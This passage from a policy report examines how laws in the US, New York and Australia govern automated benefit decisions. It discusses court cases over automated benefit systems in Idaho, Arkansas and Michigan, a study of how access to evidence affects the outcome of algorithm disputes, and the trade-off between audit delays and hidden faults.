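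In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as one about access to benefits. The agency must test and monitor the system, have someone who did not build it review the impact assessment, and offer human review or an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. However, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. This leaves the decision with an employee of the agency, although the officer must report the waiver to the budget office.

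The memorandum binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so the memorandum does not cover many decisions about benefits and home care.

New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, initially went further. It required state agencies that automated decisions about public benefits to provide meaningful human review, assess the system every two years and stop using it if the results were discriminatory. Amendments signed in February 2025 shifted the emphasis to disclosure, including an inventory of AI systems kept by the state's technology office. A claimant's lawyer can use the inventory to work out what to ask about, but an agency can list a system without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

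### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended considering one. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 provisions in separate Acts that authorise automated decisions, only some with safeguards. The department's public consultation closed on 15 January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

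For now, the main legal requirement is permission to use the system. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, legislation must expressly authorise a system that makes administrative decisions under an Act. This would stop an agency from quietly automating a decision that parliament gave to an official, but parliament could still authorise a bad system.

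The bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, as introduced, would allow software to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They also objected that the bill would restrict internal and external review just as more decisions became automatic.

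On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to require transparency, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to review across government (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, including the one for an audit body. Without such a body, agencies would still largely test their own systems.

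A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). It avoids one common loophole by covering simple rules, and even some uses of Microsoft Excel, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making*. It avoids another by covering software that is a key factor in a human's decision, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. But it doesn't require agencies to test their systems.

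### Systems that the rules miss

The next table applies four of these rules to systems from earlier sections, as if each system operated in the country where the rule applies. The answers are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a court might disagree.

| System | EU AI Act | EU limit on solely automated decisions | Canada's directive | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-seeker cancellations: fixed rules, and software cancels | Probably not | Probably | Yes | No |
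| Home-care levels: fixed rules with fitted weights, and an official signs | Unclear | Yes, if signing is a formality | Yes | Unclear |
| Checks on benefit advances: a learned model flags, and an official decides | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps not |

The first row is the most troubling because the AI Act's definition excludes software that only applies rules written by people, and the US memorandum has a similar exclusion. Australia's job-seeker software used that kind of rule when it unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments. A law that covers only learned models would not apply to such software, and might encourage an agency to describe a complicated formula as mere rules.

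The third row shows the opposite problem. An official decides on each benefit advance, so a law about "solely" automated decisions probably doesn't apply, even if the model sends far more people from one group to be checked. The EDPS recommends presuming that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. It cites police in Durham, England, who often followed a tool's predictions of reoffending although they made the final decision. An agency that wants to rebut this presumption could publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

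Self-assessment leaves another gap, because the AI Act lets suppliers of benefits systems certify their own compliance without an outside inspector. If a system does not profile people, its supplier may even conclude that it is not high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The supplier still has to document that conclusion and register the system, though the 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry. These records help any later auditor, but no one is required to carry out an audit.

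An approval can also remain valid after the system has changed. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the supplier of a learning system planned and documented in advance. This exception is sensible, because nobody could reassess software like Greece's border-testing system every day, but it means that one approval could cover hundreds of different versions. The approval would be more useful if it set limits, such as a maximum gap between groups, and lapsed when the system exceeded one.

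As the job-seeker case showed, a change in the law should also trigger a reassessment, and so should a change in the population or the data.

### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Courts in three American states had to deal with such systems without a law specific to AI. In Idaho, Medicaid pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. The state set each person's annual budget with a spreadsheet formula whose weights were learned from past cases and then fixed. When many budgets fell sharply, families asked how the state had calculated them, and officials replied that the formula was a trade secret.

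The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in 2012, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose its budget formula. This let experts examine how the formula was built, and they found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the past records as incomplete or implausible. A formula fitted to the remaining records could be badly wrong for people unlike those in them, and nobody could have learned this from a single budget letter.

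In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool set budgets arbitrarily and violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes something away. He criticised both the formula and the state's failure to explain the cuts. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

The court's review was close to the misalignment audit described at the start, since it compared what the formula did with what the law guaranteed. But the case took four years, and it began only because people with disabilities found lawyers willing to take on about 4,000 clients.

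### Arkansas and the missing rule

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a Medicaid recipient needed. An algorithm then began sorting recipients into tiers, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had been receiving 56 hours a week. Her reassessment reduced this to 32, although her condition had not improved. Much like an Australian aged care assessor, the nurse could not change the result.

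Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in federal and state courts. Under questioning, the state's witnesses and the algorithm's designer had to work through real cases by hand, which exposed errors the state had missed. The software supplier had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

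In *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas Department of Human Services*, state judge Wendell Griffen stopped the system in May 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice that it was adopting the algorithm, not because of these errors in the code. State law treated the change as a new rule, so people should have had a chance to read it and object.

Winning on procedure spared the plaintiffs from having to prove how many hours each person needed, which experts could have disputed for years. But a procedural ruling leaves an agency free to adopt the same formula again after proper notice. Arkansas chose a different assessment system, which it introduced in 2019. A public comment period would have been more useful if the department had also published the hours that the old and new methods gave the same people.

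### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency began using its MiDAS software in October 2013. The faults that claimants described in their lawsuits were largely in fixed rules. The software compared claims with employers' records, and it could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over weeks when the person had not worked. Robodebt wrongly averaged annual income in the same way. MiDAS then sent questions to the claimant's online account, which some people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest.

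The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Fraud accusations were wrong much less often when officials took part, but 44% is still a terrible error rate. We can't tell from this comparison how much the officials helped, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. A law that exempted every case with "some human involvement" would not have covered nearly 10,000 false accusations.

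A federal settlement in 2017 required human review before the agency found anyone guilty of fraud. In the separate state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. That ruling made the $20 million settlement possible. By then the agency had seized wages and tax refunds, and some of the people it had wrongly accused had gone bankrupt.

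### What access to evidence can achieve

In Idaho and Arkansas, the plaintiffs made progress when they could see how the system worked. Stewart's study of 168 disputes over algorithms in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 suggests that this is common. It sorts the disputes by how much evidence the people affected obtained.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
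|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against internet platforms. American law gives platforms immunity from many claims about what their users post, and evidence cannot help much against that immunity.

The large gap between success rates of 93% with any access and 9% without is not the effect of access alone. Stewart searched the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, which gave about 800 initial results, and added published regulatory actions and cases from academic surveys, journalists and campaigners. The regulatory actions he included were consent decrees, formal findings and settlements of more than $50,000. Almost all of these count as successes by definition, and regulators usually have access to evidence. An investigation that obtained the evidence and found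 nothing wrong would seldom appear in the sample.

Stewart acknowledges most of these selection effects, including that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. He also coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 47, so he was consistent, but another researcher might have coded them differently.

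The text and the appendix also classify some cases differently. The text describes the disputes over Redfin's property listings and LinkedIn's salary estimates as failures despite access, but the appendix lists both as having no access. The appendix contains 13 failures without access instead of ten, which would lower the success rate for cases without access from 9% to 7%. The broad pattern still holds, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

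The 30 government benefits cases, which include Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan, look even more one-sided. In the appendix, all 20 resolved cases with access succeeded, compared with one of the three without it. But the list includes Robodebt, where much of the evidence came after the victory. That case is dated to the Royal Commission's report in 2023, four years after the government had conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful.

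The study's more useful finding may be about explanations. In four cases people received a detailed explanation but no underlying evidence, and all four failed. That is a very small sample, but the reason is easy to see. A letter that says "your care level is 3 because you can walk unaided" explains the result but doesn't help someone find out that the software misread a diagnosis.

Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to see how the result changes, without seeing the code. An Arkansas recipient could have removed diabetes from her file and found that her hours of care stayed the same. For fraud detection, where people could use the tests to learn how to avoid being caught, he would give access only to licensed representatives. The agency would need to keep the exact version of the system that made the decision, and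 many agencies don't. The tests would also be better at finding coding errors than at showing whether 32 hours of care is enough.

### Ombudsmen, auditors, information requests and courts

| Route | Example | What it obtained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Australian job-seeker payments | Internal emails and accepted recommendations | Usually cannot order a change |
| State auditor | Australian age pension | An estimate of all wrong payments | Rarely puts individual cases right |
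| Information request | British benefit advances | An unpublished fairness analysis | The agency can refuse or delete passages |
| Court | Idaho home care | The formula and a ruling against it | Slow, and needs a claimant with a lawyer |

An ombudsman costs the complainant nothing and can read documents that an agency would never publish. The agency can still decline the ombudsman's advice, as Australia's health department did when it only noted the call for overrides in aged care.

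State auditors are better placed to measure the scale of a problem. Australia's national auditor estimated that between July 2021 and June 2024 the age pension was underpaid by A$1.33 billion and overpaid by A$3.67 billion, figures that Brennan and colleagues cite as a warning about automation. The totals do not show how much of the error the payment software caused, since an out-of-date income record would also make a payment wrong. An auditor could separate the two causes by recalculating a sample of payments, first from the recorded facts and then from the true ones. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms directly and found that six did not meet its basic requirements.

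Information requests take little effort, but only for someone who knows what to request. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information regulator (OAIC), reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, iTnews reported. The Attorney-General's Department says agencies already have to publish operational information, which may include their use of automated decision-making.

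Of the four, only courts can order an agency to stop. But their orders can take years to help anyone, as in South Africa, where the government's appeal suspended the ruling on the relief grant. A court also rules only on the cases people bring, so it may correct an unlawful notice without learning that the formula behind it underestimates the needs of thousands of other people.

Information requests, audits and court action work better together. An information request can reveal that a test exists, an auditor can measure the errors, and a court can compel an agency that ignores both to comply. A legal duty to keep records of each decision would help all three.

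### When an audit delays a payment

Governments reply that audits take money and time, and that part of the burden falls on people waiting for help. The money is usually the weaker objection. Deloitte's review of the job-seeker software cost about A$439,000 before Deloitte refunded part of the fee, and Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on developing and testing its model. Both sums are small compared with a national benefits budget, though a small council might struggle to afford them.

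Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose that staff take 30 days to decide on an application, new software would take five, and 10,000 people apply each month. A three-month audit before launch makes 30,000 people wait 25 days longer, or 750,000 days in total. Now suppose that the software has a hidden fault which wrongly refuses 500 people a month, that nobody notices for two years, and that each person needs 120 days to get the money. The fault makes 12,000 people wait a total of 1.44 million days.

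If the audit is certain to find such a fault, it saves more waiting than it causes only when the chance of a fault is above 52%. That high threshold gives an agency that wants to launch quickly a real argument, although counting days understates the harm of a wrongful refusal. Someone can lose their home after 120 days without income, while a slightly longer wait for many people may not have that effect.

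The agency can avoid most of the conflict by auditing refusals first. Suppose the software would approve 8,000 of the 10,000 applications. The agency could pay those people at once and have staff handle the other 2,000 during the audit. The delay would fall to 150,000 days, and the audit would be worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault were above about 10%. Brennan and colleagues draw a similar distinction for disability support, proposing that software should generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person.

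During those three months, the agency would pay some people who do not qualify. It could estimate how many by checking a random sample of the approvals, and could decide in advance not to reclaim money from anyone who had answered honestly. An audit of software that is already running need not delay anything, because auditors can work from past cases while payments continue. If the auditors find a fault, the agency should pause only cuts and cancellations.
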